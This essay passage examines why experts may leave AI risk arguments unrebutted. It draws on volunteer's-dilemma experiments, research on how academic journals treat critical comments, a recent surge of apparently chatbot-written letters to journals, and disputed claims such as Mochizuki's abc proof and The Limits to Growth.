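If some people enjoy doing a good deed enough to want to do it themselves, a large group can find a volunteer with little or no noise. Bergstrom and colleagues designed an experiment to count the people who race to volunteer, those who wait for someone else to do it, and those who stay out. They gave $10 to every member of a group except one. Any of the others could offer to give up $1 ($4 in some sessions), and the experimenters would then pay the member left out $9 (or $6), the same amount as the donor had left. One donor was enough, and only the first to volunteer had to pay.

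People had 30 seconds to volunteer and did not learn whether anyone else had. They could ask the computer to enter them at the first possible instant or the last. Someone who is willing to pay but would prefer that another person did should choose the last instant. Bergstrom and colleagues therefore counted those who chose the first instant as wanting to do the deed themselves. They counted refusals in rounds with only one possible donor to identify those who would rather leave the deed undone.

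| | $1, anonymous | $1, donor named | $4, anonymous | $4, donor named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered at the first instant | 22% | 36% | 15% | 19% |
| Refused when nobody else could help | 21% | 17% | 40% | 42% |

Many of the others were last-resort types. Where the experimenters named donors, they did so in front of the whole room at the end of the session, the closest equivalent to academic credit in these experiments. Recognition raised the share of keen volunteers by 14 percentage points when volunteering cost $1 but only by 4 points when it cost $4, a difference well within the margin of error. Group size had no detectable effect on this share, as we would expect of people who don't care whether somebody else would step in.

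The lowest of the four figures is 15%. If 20 experts could write a rebuttal and each has a 15% chance of being keen to write it, the chance that none is keen is 0.85^20, or about 4%. Even a small field would then almost always produce a rebuttal without anyone having to wait.

But that 15% comes from people who could do a good deed for $4, while a rebuttal may take months of work. The keen share of anonymous volunteers had already fallen from 22% to 15% when the price rose from $1 to $4. If only 1% of experts are keen to do months of work, the chance that none of the 20 is keen rises to 82%.

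| Share of experts who are keen | None among 20 capable experts | None among 100 | None among 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 67% | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

Nobody has measured the true share, but Bergstrom and colleagues cite rates for some more demanding real-world acts. About 8% of eligible Americans give blood in a given year. About 2% of eligible Americans and 5% of eligible Germans have joined a bone marrow registry, promising to undergo a painful and time-consuming procedure if a patient needs it. Registered marrow donors in the experiment were also about 14 percentage points more likely to volunteer at the first instant, although there were only 23 of them. If the share for rebuttals were also 2%, an argument would probably go unanswered in a field with 20 capable experts, but very probably not in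 one with 500.

These percentages are based only on keen experts, so they overstate how often nobody would write, because some last-resort experts would eventually write. They are also calculated as if experts decided independently, which may bias them in the other direction, because the same journal policy may discourage all of them.

Some of the people who volunteered at the first instant may also not have been keen to pay. After each round, the experimenters asked those who had volunteered whether they would prefer to pay or to let another volunteer do so. In three of the four conditions, more than three-quarters of the first-instant volunteers said they would rather pay. When volunteering cost $4 and donors were named, only about half said so. Perhaps the rest felt that coming forward promptly was the right thing to do. The unlucky player gets the money whatever the volunteer's motive,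 but a sense of duty strong enough to make someone give up $4 might not sustain them through the months of reading needed for a careful rebuttal.

### A job with a purpose

People gave up money in the games described so far, but Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, asked volunteers to do extra work. They hired more than 2,000 people through an online labour platform to rate 30 user comments for hate speech, which paid €0.90 and took about 15 minutes. The workers then learned that their team needed one volunteer to rate another 30 comments. If anyone volunteered, each member would receive a further €0.90.

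Between 51% and 55% of people volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. In a team of 300, that meant about 150 people offered to do one person's job. Hillenbrand and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,733 workers and found almost the same rates. Afterwards, 93% of the workers correctly remembered the size of their team, so they had not overlooked it. They also responded to incentives. Among workers whose bonus depended only on themselves, 68% agreed to a second round, compared with 27% of those offered no bonus.

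That last figure is notable because these workers agreed to another 15 minutes of dull work for nothing. Some may have wanted to be useful, and others to please an employer. An expert who thinks of a rebuttal as a service to her field may also want to be useful, but no employer is asking her for one.

Hillenbrand and colleagues suspected that a sense of purpose made people stop calculating. In the main experiment, researchers were going to use the ratings in studies of hate speech. In a follow-up with 338 people, the experimenters told some workers that nobody would use the second set of ratings, so that the bonus was their only reason to volunteer.

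| | Team of 3 | Team of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers would use the work | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Nobody would use the work | 71.9% | 55.1% |

Volunteering was 17 points lower in the larger team when the work had no further use, so the effect of team size returned. It was 9 points lower when the work did have a use, a gap small enough to be chance. The difference between those two gaps could easily be chance too, because its margin of error is around 20 points if the four conditions were about equal in size. The result suggests that purpose matters but does not establish it. The finding that team size made no difference in the main experiment is much more secure.

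A rebuttal has a purpose, at least for an expert who believes the argument misleads people. If the explanation is right, the number of colleagues who could write one should affect such an expert's decision less than the equilibrium formula predicts.

Hillenbrand and colleagues also asked workers how likely it was that someone else on their team would volunteer. Workers who thought this more likely were more likely to volunteer themselves, by about half a percentage point for every point of confidence, although in theory a worker who is sure that someone else will volunteer should decline. They may have wanted to do what they thought a decent colleague would do. But the experimenters measured these beliefs and did not assign them, so workers who had already decided to volunteer may have assumed that others would too.

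If experts behave in the same way, a long silence from their colleagues might discourage them from writing a rebuttal, the opposite of its effect on waiting players. An expert who learned that none of her colleagues intended to write one might conclude that people in her field don't do such things. From outside, a field that was silent for this reason would look much like one in which the reward is too low, but the first careful rebuttal would encourage others.

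### From a few minutes to several months

Everyone in these experiments was able to do what the group needed, so the results are no evidence for or against the idea that AI risk arguments go unanswered because people are unable to rebut them. The experiments also show that the relevant group size is the number of experts who could write a sound rebuttal, which may be far smaller than the number who doubt the argument.

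Most of the designs also hid each person's choice from the others. Experts can look up whether anyone has published a rebuttal, so they have less reason than Darley and Latané's students to assume that someone else is already responding, although they can't see their colleagues' unfinished drafts. The game in *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* (Babcock, Recalde and colleagues, 2017) is closer to the experts' situation in this respect. Groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer, and the round ended as soon as one came forward. The volunteer received $1.25 and the other two $2 each. If time ran out, all three received $1.

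The groups found a volunteer 84% of the time, compared with 54% in the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike. The success rate fell from 88% in the first five rounds to 80% in the last five, so experience did not make people more helpful. Although participants could see that nobody had acted, two-thirds of the volunteers came forward only in the last two seconds, prompted by the approaching deadline. Replies to an AI risk argument have no deadline unless an event such as a parliamentary hearing sets one.

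The same researchers studied how people divide work that helps an organisation but does little for their careers. Over ten rounds, women volunteered 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times. The difference disappeared when everyone in a session was the same sex, so it probably came from what people expected of each other rather than a fixed difference in willingness. When outsiders could ask one group member to volunteer, they asked women more often, and women agreed more often. Among experts, similar expectations may determine who is seen as the obvious person to write a rebuttal.

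Babcock and colleagues also report what happened when a large public university emailed 3,271 faculty members to ask for volunteers for faculty senate committees. Of these, 3.7% volunteered, 4.3% declined and 92% did not reply. Committee work takes time that could go into research. In a separate survey of 48 academics at Carnegie Mellon University, about 90% ranked both writing a paper and speaking at conferences above committee work as a route to promotion.

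If experts were as willing to write rebuttals as these academics were to join committees, the chance that nobody volunteered would be 47% among 20 capable experts and 2% among 100. The true chance could be lower, because many academics who care about their subject have little interest in university administration, and a rebuttal is a publication with the author's name on it. It could also be higher, because these academics were each asked to volunteer, whereas a sceptical expert usually has to think of writing a rebuttal herself. A rebuttal may also be much more work than a committee, and how much it helps her career depends on how journals and employers value it.

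## What critics earn in academic journals

An academic who finds a mistake in a published paper can usually correct it only by sending a critical comment to the same journal, which may print it with a reply from the paper's authors. Researchers have studied how many journals accept such comments, how often the comments are cited, and whether they harm the criticised papers. Their findings give some idea of *r*, the private reward for a rebuttal, and of the risk of writing one and getting no reward.

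### Getting a comment into print

Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, examined the 15 journals with the highest citation rates in each of 22 disciplines. Of these 330 journals, 207 (63%) accepted criticism of their own papers, as letters, longer commentaries or online comments.

| Discipline | Journals that accepted critiques, out of 15 |
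|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 15 |
| Neuroscience and behaviour | 14 |
| Psychiatry and psychology | 10 |
| Computer science | 7 |
| Social sciences | 5 |
| Economics and business | 3 |
| Mathematics | 2 |

More than half of the leading computer science journals therefore had no place for a critical comment. Philosophy was not among the 22 disciplines.

Journals that do accept comments often keep them short. Among those that set a word limit, the median was 500 words for a letter and 1,200 for a commentary. Most set no deadline, but among those that did, the median was 8 weeks after the original paper for letters and 26 weeks for commentaries. The Lancet allowed 250 words within two weeks, and the New England Journal of Medicine allowed 175 words within three. Listing the five premises of the AI risk argument takes more than 100 words, so nobody could state the argument fairly and answer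 it in 175 words.

To see how often critics used these openings, Hardwicke and colleagues sampled 2,066 research articles published in the 207 journals in 2018. They found published critiques of 39 articles (1.9%). Because some journals don't link critiques to their targets, the researchers also measured the share of critiques in a similar sample, which was 5.6%. Neither figure measures how many errors go uncorrected, because many papers contain no serious error. They found no critiques in computer science by either method. But they had only 70 computer science articles, and at a rate of 1.9%, a sample that small would contain no criticised article about a quarter of the time.

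The 39 articles drew 58 critiques. The original authors replied to 44 of these, and in 41 replies they stood by their main claims. Two critiques led to a published correction. A critic should therefore not expect a public concession. The replies don't show that the critics were mistaken, because authors have an interest in defending their work and Hardwicke and colleagues did not judge who was right.

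Thirty-five of the 58 critiques appeared in clinical medicine. Across all disciplines, the median critique was 251 words long, and 51 of the 58 contained no new data or analysis. Twelve of the 39 articles drew more than one critique, so some critics wrote even though others did too. This resembles the laboratory games, in which many people volunteer for a small task. But Hardwicke and colleagues warn that their data cannot explain why disciplines differ, and medicine may have a stronger tradition of correspondence.

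Editors also turn down some comments, which the published record leaves out. *She sent a letter pointing out problems with a published article* (2021), a blog post, describes how a doctoral student, Claudia Troccoli, re-analysed a paper from a leading economics journal and found a statistical mistake that, according to the post, invalidated its main results. Two referees supported her comment, but six months after she submitted it, the editor rejected it because he had just learned that the journal had an unwritten policy against comments. *While critique is certainly an important part of improving scientific fields* (2021), a post on the same blog, takes its title from another journal's reply to a critic. That journal had published the papers being criticised, but it did not want to encourage articles that only criticise other people's methods.

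Nobody knows how common such refusals are. But they matter for the inability explanation, because someone who searches only the journals can't tell whether an editor rejected a sound rebuttal or nobody was able to write one.

They also lower the reward that an expert can expect. Suppose a rebuttal would take her 300 hours and bring her credit worth 400 hours if a journal accepted it. If she were certain of acceptance, she would write it whatever her colleagues did. If she puts the chance at one in two, the credit is worth only 200 hours on average, which leaves a net loss of 100 hours. Even if she can still answer the argument by posting a rejected rebuttal online, she will write it only if having an answer is worth more than 100 hours to her. She also has a reason to wait for someone else to write one. After a rejection, a researcher can send an ordinary article to another journal, but has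 few other places to send a comment. The second blog post names only two journals that welcome criticism of papers published elsewhere, *Sociological Science* and *Econ Journal Watch*.

### Citations to comments and to their targets

*Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) tracked all 56 comments published from 2010 to 2020 in the American Economic Review, one of the most prestigious journals in economics. The comments received about 7 citations a year each on average, while the papers they criticised received about 74 a year over the same period. Half of the comments received less than 11% as many citations as the papers they criticised, and none received more than 40%.

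Ankel-Peters and colleagues then plotted citations to the criticised papers before and after each comment, and saw no drop. In 46 of the 56 cases, annual citations were higher afterwards. Citations to a successful paper usually rise for years anyway, so they compared the 20 most cited targets with other papers from the same issues, and found similar trends. They also ran a statistical test on the 40 papers with enough data. Growth in citations had slowed significantly for 23 of them, but citations had begun to fall for only five. Some comments may therefore have had a modest effect that was not visible in the plots.

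Careful readers overlooked the comments too. When authors in the AER and two leading review journals cited a criticised paper, they also cited the comment in only 41 of 205 cases. After a comment appeared, the original authors cited their criticised papers in 190 articles and mentioned the comment in 22 of those.

Banobi and colleagues had found much the same in fisheries science. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, their 2011 study covered seven papers from Nature and Science that other scientists had rebutted. Researchers cited the seven papers 17 times as often as the rebuttals. They cited the papers no less often after the rebuttals appeared, and only 5% of nearly 3,000 citations were critical. Some researchers cited a rebuttal as if it agreed with the paper it attacked.

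Banobi and colleagues also describe a projection that fish stocks would collapse by 2048, which drew 11 rebuttals. In 2010 a journalist repeated the projection (with the wrong year) in a news report. The journalist mentioned neither the rebuttals nor a later paper in which the projection's author and many of his critics together expected stocks to recover in half of the ecosystems they had studied closely. The original claim was still repeated even though fisheries scientists had clearly not left the work of rebutting it to one another.

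A reader of the blog objected that people in his field stop citing a discredited paper, so nobody needs to cite the rebuttal. That can't have happened to the seven fisheries papers, because their citations didn't fall. It might have happened to a few of the AER papers, which drew a comment within two years of publication and which hardly anyone cited afterward.

The largest study is Chen, Murray and colleagues' *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024). They collected more than 3,000 critical letters from Nature, Science, the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) and a family of physics journals. They then matched criticised papers with uncriticised ones of similar age and citation count from the same journal and field. Over the next three years, the two groups gained citations at statistically indistinguishable rates, except in one set of physics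 journals, where the criticised papers did slightly better. Researchers whose papers were criticised did not become less productive or less cited either.

Chen and colleagues think the letters more likely had little effect because readers never saw them than because they were weak. They checked a sample by hand and found that most rested on substantial work, such as partial replications or new data. The share of papers citing a criticised article that also cited the letter was only about 10% for the general science journals and 15% for the physics journals, and it declined with time. Papers that cited both tended to be the closest to them in topic, which suggests that specialists notice a critique while people from other fields read only the original.

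Low visibility reduces *b* as well as *r*. An expert may want an AI risk argument answered because it misleads people, but an answer that few of them see is worth less to her. The expert in the earlier example valued an answer at 250 hours, expected credit worth 100, and needed 300 hours to write it. If she comes to believe that only one reader in seven will ever learn of her rebuttal, its value to her falls to about 36 hours. Adding the credit brings the total to about 136 hours, less than half of what she would spend writing. She had been waiting for a colleague to write the answer, but now she would not write it even if she knew that nobody else would.

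Citations are an imperfect measure of a comment's influence, since a comment can change readers' minds without being cited. The figures of 7 and 74 also exaggerate what a critic gives up, because someone who comments on a famous paper did not have the option of writing that paper. Her alternative is whatever else she could have done with those months, which none of these studies measured. The studies also didn't follow critics' careers. Chen and colleagues looked only at what happened to the people who were criticised.

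### Why economists write fewer comments

Economics journals used to print many more comments, so the field offers a test of what discourages critics. Coelho, De Worken-Eley and McClure (2005) concluded in *Decline in Critical Commentary, 1963–2004* that top economics journals had "virtually eliminated" comments and replies over four decades. Dollery, Byrnes and Akimova reported the same trend in Australian journals in *The Curtailment of Critical Commentary in Australian Economics*. Ankel-Peters and colleagues found that comments made up more than 10% of papers in the American Economic Review throughout the 1980s and into the 1990s, but only 2–3% in recent years.

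When asked, every editor of the American Economic Review since 1985 agreed that the journal had never explicitly changed its policy on comments. Orley Ashenfelter suggested that comments earn fewer "points" than other publications in tenure decisions. He thought universities had probably begun counting publications this way in the 1980s. Robert Moffitt, a later editor, suspected that many people don't see a comment as a strong entry on a CV. He added that a critic can expect months of argument with the original authors.

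The AER sends each comment to the author of the criticised paper as one of its referees. In the survey by Ankel-Peters and colleagues, some critics said that the original authors would not engage with their objections or withheld their data. One original author complained that his critics had picked their most damaging result "to score some cheap points to get a publication". Most people on both sides described the exchange as positive or neutral when it did not lead to a published reply, but a considerable share on each side were unhappy with it when it did. For a critic who dislikes conflict, such unpleasantness is part of *c*.

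These accounts concern the people who write comments, while Robert Whaples looked at editors in *The Costs of Critical Commentary in Economics Journals*. Klein (2006), in *Citations and Critical Commentary*, summarises his argument that editors came to care how often their journals were cited after a new index began counting citations across the social sciences in the 1970s. Ordinary articles receive more citations per page than comments, so editors gave the space to articles.

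Coelho and McClure (2006), in *Why Has Critical Commentary Been Curtailed at Top Economics Journals?*, object that whether a piece is a comment explains only 1–3% of the variation in citations per page. This objection is weak because an editor who wanted citations would care about the average difference between articles and comments. That difference could be large and still explain little of the variation, since citations vary enormously even among ordinary articles.

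Coelho and McClure's own theory is that editors wanted to be cited themselves. In *Quality Control in Economics*, Laband, Tollison and Karahan (2002) counted how often ordinary articles in the AER cited the journal's editors and editorial board. Coelho and McClure then did the same for comments and replies.

| Year | Citations to AER editors and board per ordinary article | Per comment or reply |
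|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1990 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 1995 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 2000 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The gap in 2000 is large, but that year's figure for comments comes from only 12 pieces, and there was almost no gap in 1995. Comments also have shorter reference lists, so they would cite editors less often even if editors paid no attention to citations. The table shows that editors had something to gain from printing fewer comments, but it doesn't show that this influenced them.

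The citation index started in 1973, but comments were still common in the AER throughout the 1980s. This timing fits Ashenfelter's account better, although he was relying on memory and the decline began earlier at some other journals. *Critical Decline?* (2005), a blog post, offers the simpler theory that each journal page had become more valuable, because economists had multiplied over the century while the top journals were largely the same few and published about as much as before. This may explain part of the early decline, but it works less well for recent decades. Ben Bernanke, who edited the AER in the early 2000s, was a little surprised that comments had become rarer, because the association that publishes the journal now has far more space to fill.

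Papers may also have improved. Laband and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to authors putting more work into their papers before publication, which leaves less to correct afterwards. Pinelopi Goldberg, another former AER editor, similarly suggested that today's longer papers include more checks and leave fewer questions open. If they are right, the scarcity of comments is partly good news. But economists still find serious problems in published work, and some of the 56 recent comments challenge the main claim of the paper they address.

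A change in the kind of research may also have contributed. Most comments in the AER in the 1980s were theoretical. Its authors then turned increasingly to data, but comments on empirical papers did not increase to match. A critic can check a proof with pencil and paper but needs the data to check a statistical result. The AER made authors share their data from 2005, which must have made checking easier, yet comments remained rare. This suggests that the difficulty of checking was not the only obstacle. Comments would also stay rare if critics got too little credit for them or if there was less to correct.

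None of these economists proposed that critics were waiting for each other, although free-riding is a standard idea in economics. The volunteer's dilemma would not explain much of the decline. The number of economists grew, but in the basic model, adding potential critics beyond the first ten barely raises the chance that nobody writes a critique, and economics had far more than ten by 1980.

### When criticism pays

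Critics seem to prefer prominent targets, which they would have no reason to do if they gained nothing from attacking a paper. Chen and colleagues ranked papers in each journal by their early citations. If critics had picked papers at random, the average target would have ranked at the 50th percentile. It ranked at the 68th in PNAS, but only at the 54th in Physical Review Letters, a leading physics journal.

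Chen and colleagues think the main reason is that more people read a famous paper, so someone is more likely to spot a flaw. Editors may also favour critiques of papers their readers know. Esther Duflo, a recent AER editor, said the journal publishes comments that overturn results in very influential papers or contribute to method. Either way, an expert who wants credit does better to criticise something famous. AI risk arguments are famous, so a lack of credit for critics is a weaker explanation for the reported shortage of rebuttals.

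A comment can also be worth more to its author than its citations suggest. Ankel-Peters and colleagues compared the people who wrote comments in the AER with those they criticised:

| | Authors of comments | Authors of the criticised papers |
|---|---|---|
| Years since doctorate | 9 | 15 |
| Earlier papers in the top five economics journals | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Share with fewer than 100 citations in the year before the comment | 63% | 22% |

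A comment in the AER is valuable to someone with one or two papers in leading journals, even if it counts for less than an article. Seniority may also explain part of the gap in citations. In the 15 cases where the critics were more prominent by at least one measure, their comments received 22% as many citations as the papers they criticized, compared with 14% overall.

The age difference may also arise because senior researchers have better uses for their time or don't want to quarrel with colleagues, which would leave criticism to people at the start of their careers. In terms of the models, the obvious author would then be the person who gains most from a modest amount of credit, rather than the person who knows most.

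Critics can also publish their criticism as a full paper instead of a comment. Bernanke thought that what used to be comments might now appear this way, and Moffitt thought many people prefer to write an original paper that criticises the earlier one openly or by implication. Some philosophers have answered AI risk arguments this way. If most critics do this, criticism has fallen less than the number of comments has.

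There is some evidence against this in empirical economics. In a companion paper, *Do Economists Replicate?*, Ankel-Peters and colleagues found few studies in leading journals whose purpose was to check someone else's result, even counting those not labelled as comments. But they were looking for re-analyses and repeated studies, so they would not have counted an article that rejects a premise of a theoretical argument and develops an alternative.

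Criticism can do much better as original research. The final version of *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, a study of comments by Ankel-Peters and colleagues, appeared as a full article in *Economic Inquiry* in 2025. The journal's editors chose it as the best article of the year, according to *2025 Best EI Article Award Announced*, a notice from WEAI, the association behind the journal. The article criticises a whole discipline and reports new data about it, so its success doesn't mean that an editor would welcome a refutation of one argument. But an expert who could turn her objection to an AI risk argument into a new result, for instance about how fast AI research can speed itself up, would probably earn more than one who only pointed out the mistake.

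### Letters that cost almost nothing

Since 2023, journals have been seeing what happens when critical letters take very little effort to write. In July 2025 the physician Carlos Chaccour and the statistician Matthew Rudd published a paper on malaria in the New England Journal of Medicine. Science's *Letters to scientific journals surge as ‘prolific debutante’ authors likely use AI* (2025) reports that two days later an editor sent them a well-written letter with "robust objections". The letter cited Chaccour's earlier research in support, but according to an article from McGill University, that research did not support the objections.

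One author had published no letters before 2025, then published 84 that year on 58 topics. Another went from no letters in one year to 234 in the next. *Robot pen pals*, a November 2025 preprint by Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues, reports abnormal growth in published letters from 2023 to 2025. Much of it came from a small group of authors whose combined output had been in the bottom 5% from 2005 to 2022 and then rose to the top 5%. Marketplace's *AI-generated "letters to the editor" are flooding academic publications* (2025) notes that the growth began at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing and the range of topics make it very likely that many of these authors used chatbots, although they don't prove it for any particular letter.

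The usual explanation is that these letter writers want longer publication lists, and the New York Times' *The Editor Got a Letter From ‘Dr. B.S.’* reports that this was probably their aim. If so, a published letter must carry some credit, at least where they work. A chatbot may cut *c* from a day's work to a few minutes, and then even a very small *r* exceeds it. In that case, the model predicts that people will rush to publish whether or not anyone else is writing.

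The surge therefore supports the idea that effort and credit determine how many critiques appear. It is much weaker evidence about careful critiques, because nobody is an expert on 58 topics and a letter that misreports its own sources does not refute anything. If editors and hiring committees come to distrust letters, genuine ones will earn less credit. Honest critics may already be losing out, since Chaccour and colleagues found that the prolific newcomers took their share of published letters largely from everyone else.

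### Arguments in books, reports and forum posts

Most of this evidence concerns papers that report data or experiments. Of the 53 papers criticised in the AER, 33 used existing datasets and only a few were purely theoretical. Hardwicke et al. and Chen et al. included some theoretical work but did not report on it separately. The best-known AI risk arguments rest mainly on reasoning and appeared in books, reports and forum posts.

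No journal had published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so a critic had no journal to send a comment to. The nearest equivalent is a book review, and Klein suspects that reviews attract even fewer citations than comments, which would give editors even less reason to print them. But the critic didn't have to finish within eight weeks or stop at 500 words. She could write a full article, send it to any journal, and have it count as a full article when she applied for a job. Low credit for comments therefore doesn't fully explain why few experts have refuted the book. The low-reward explanation works only if full articles on the subject also bring little reward, perhaps because machine learning editors regard the subject as outside their field, or because an article that only finds fault contains no new result.

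AI risk arguments now appear in journals too. Bareis and colleagues found 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Outside clinical medicine, Hardwicke and colleagues found that about 1% of articles had a critique attached and that critiques made up about 3.5% of the pieces in their second count. If critics treated the 81 papers like any others, they would have written between one and three critical comments on the whole set.

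## Disputed claims in other fields that waited for a refutation

Mathematics, environmental forecasting and psychology have each had famous claims that many experts doubted. We can't learn how critics treat such claims from average rates for ordinary papers, but much of the arguing happened in public, so we can see how long critics took to answer and what the work involved.

### A proof that hardly anyone could read

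In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers that he said proved the abc conjecture, which David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé had proposed in 1985. The conjecture concerns sums such as 3 + 125 = 128, in which the three whole numbers share no common factor. The product of the primes that divide these numbers, counting each prime once, is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. Usually this product is larger than the sum, but here it is much smaller. The conjecture is that for any exponent greater than 1, the sum exceeds the product raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases. A proof would settle many other questions about whole numbers, so number theorists badly wanted to know whether Mochizuki was right.

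Few mathematicians could judge Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture. He had worked alone for about 20 years on the theory behind it, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), according to Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern*. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, calculated in a 2017 blog post, *Latest on abc*, that a reader had to get through nearly 500 pages of the papers to follow the central theorem. The theorem takes five and a half pages to state, and Mochizuki's proof amounts to a remark that it follows from the definitions and references. Slashdot's *titans of mathematics clash over epic proof of abc conjecture*, which reposts reporting from Quanta Magazine, refers to between 12 and 18 mathematicians who had studied the proof in depth.

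Checking Mochizuki's proof required far more than the 300 hours in the earlier invented example. Woit reports in *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof* that Ivan Fesenko, a supporter of Mochizuki, argued that people should ignore sceptics who had not studied IUT continuously for two years. At 40 hours a week, that is about 4,000 hours. The reward was also doubtful, because someone who read everything and found no mistake would have little to publish, and someone who found one would still not have proved the conjecture.

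Some mathematicians also thought that the work wasn't their job. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that Mochizuki was responsible for convincing his colleagues, who had no duty to try to understand him. This attitude carries little risk in mathematics, because a conjecture stays open until someone convinces mathematicians that it has been proved. The public has no such agreed default for a warning about AI, so if a sceptic ignores the warning, other people may come to believe it.

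The silence was never complete. nLab's *Mochizuki's proof of abc* reproduces a September 2012 objection by Vesselin Dimitrov, who offered counterexamples to a theorem in the fourth paper, assuming two standard conjectures. But a counterexample to a late result doesn't show which earlier step went wrong. *easy as abc* (2022) recounts that mathematicians also held workshops in 2015 and 2016 to share the work of reading the proof, but these did not lead them to accept it. In December 2017 the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that his colleagues were very reluctant to say the argument had a problem because they couldn't point to a definite error. The immediate reason most doubters stayed silent, then, was that they couldn't identify an error, at least partly because the reading that might have revealed one took so much work.

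### The objection and what followed

In March 2018, the German number theorists Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture with him and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. That July, Scholze and Stix concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that there was no proof and that small changes would not rescue the strategy.

They objected to one inequality, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Let *H* be the quantity that the proof has to limit, *D* the quantity that is supposed to limit it, and *p* a prime number. If we leave out the error terms, Mochizuki needs

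−*H*/(2*p*) ≤ the average of (*j* × *D* − *j*² × *H*/(2*p*))

where *j* runs from 1 to (*p* − 1)/2. Take *p* = 7 as an illustration. Then *j* is 1, 2 or 3, the average of *j* is 2, and the average of *j*² is 14/3. The inequality becomes −*H*/14 ≤ 2*D* − *H*/3. Rearranged, it says that *H* is at most about 7.6 times *D*, which is a real limit.

Scholze and Stix argue that Mochizuki's reasoning supports only a version of the inequality without the factor *j*². In that version −*H*/14 ≤ 2*D* − *H*/14, so *H* cancels and leaves 0 ≤ *D*, which puts no limit on *H*. They reached this conclusion by simplifying the theory, treating certain copies of an object as the same object. They report that Mochizuki could not convince them during the week that this was a mistake.

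Mochizuki (2018), in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)*, replied that Scholze and Stix had raised their doubts vaguely and without rigorous proofs. He maintains that they equated objects that are different. His papers appeared in 2021 in a journal of which he was chief editor. When his colleagues announced in 2020 that the papers would be published, Scholze said his judgment had not changed, and the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya said the community's opinion had not changed much either, as Woit reported in another post, *Latest on abc*.

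The objection also discouraged further checking. In *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, Woit writes that mathematicians lost interest after 2018. In ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), Kedlaya says that efforts to understand IUT stalled during this period, partly because progress was slow and partly because many people believed that Scholze and Stix had found a basic inconsistency. He limited his own study too, but came to think that the apparent inconsistency was due to a miscommunication. If he is right, many experts were relying on a refutation that was weaker than they thought. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), Joshi thinks that Mochizuki never properly established that the many structures he compares exist, but that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that they can't exist.

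Kedlaya and Hoshi now belong to a team that has been trying since 2024 to express IUT in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In March 2026 the team announced that it was stuck at one point and could not yet tell whether the proof had a gap there or the members had failed to understand it. According to Hoshi, many of them saw an insurmountable obstacle in the derivation of Corollary 3.12, the result that Scholze and Stix had rejected. The team issued an interim report that July, and in *Various and Sundry* Woit reads it as identifying a precise gap.

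Mochizuki disagrees. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he calls the logic rather simple and says that his group has written a Lean outline of the last part of the disputed step, although it isn't ready for release. He also describes a vicious circle in which mathematicians won't study the papers until they are confident the theory is correct, but can't become confident without studying them. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most of the field considers the conjecture open and that hardly any expert still wants to comment.

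### A proof that experts took apart in days

On 6 August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, sent colleagues a manuscript of about 100 pages in which he claimed to prove that P is not equal to NP. Roughly, P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ, but nobody had proved it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer.

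Deolalikar's manuscript combined logic, statistical physics and the theory of computation, so few people could judge all of it, but many could judge one part. They began to do so publicly on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog and on a shared wiki. Within about a week, Neil Immerman, a specialist in the relevant branch of logic, wrote to Lipton describing serious errors in the logic. Other readers noticed that the argument seemed to apply equally to a problem that computers can solve quickly, because that problem has the same features that were supposed to make a problem hard. Deolalikar revised the manuscript but never published a corrected proof.

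The critics could expect little formal credit for blog comments, but each comment took only hours or days of work, and leading researchers were reading. The critics could also see what others had already checked, so they ran less risk of duplicating work and had less reason to assume that somebody else had dealt with a problem.

Before the critics had identified the main errors, Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, promised to add $200,000 of his own money to the prize if Deolalikar won it. This was a dismissal by the definition used here, since he did not say which step failed. But the offer still showed how confident he was that the proof was wrong, and he did not have to read the whole manuscript before making it.

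### A forecast that a research unit re-ran

In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution to explore the world's future. They concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most likely result would be a sudden fall in population and industrial capacity. The book sold millions of copies.

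Economists could object to the general reasoning of *The Limits to Growth* without running its model, and hostile reviews appeared within weeks. But showing which assumptions produced the collapse it projected required working with the model itself. A group at Sussex University's Science Policy Research Unit did this and published a book-length reply in 1973, *Thinking About the Future*, edited by Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman and others. The group found that the model no longer collapsed if resources and pollution control improved by one or two per cent every year.

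The Sussex researchers were better placed than most academics to do this work. Their employer paid them to study the effects of technology, they came from several disciplines and could divide the task, and they could publish the result as a book instead of a short comment.

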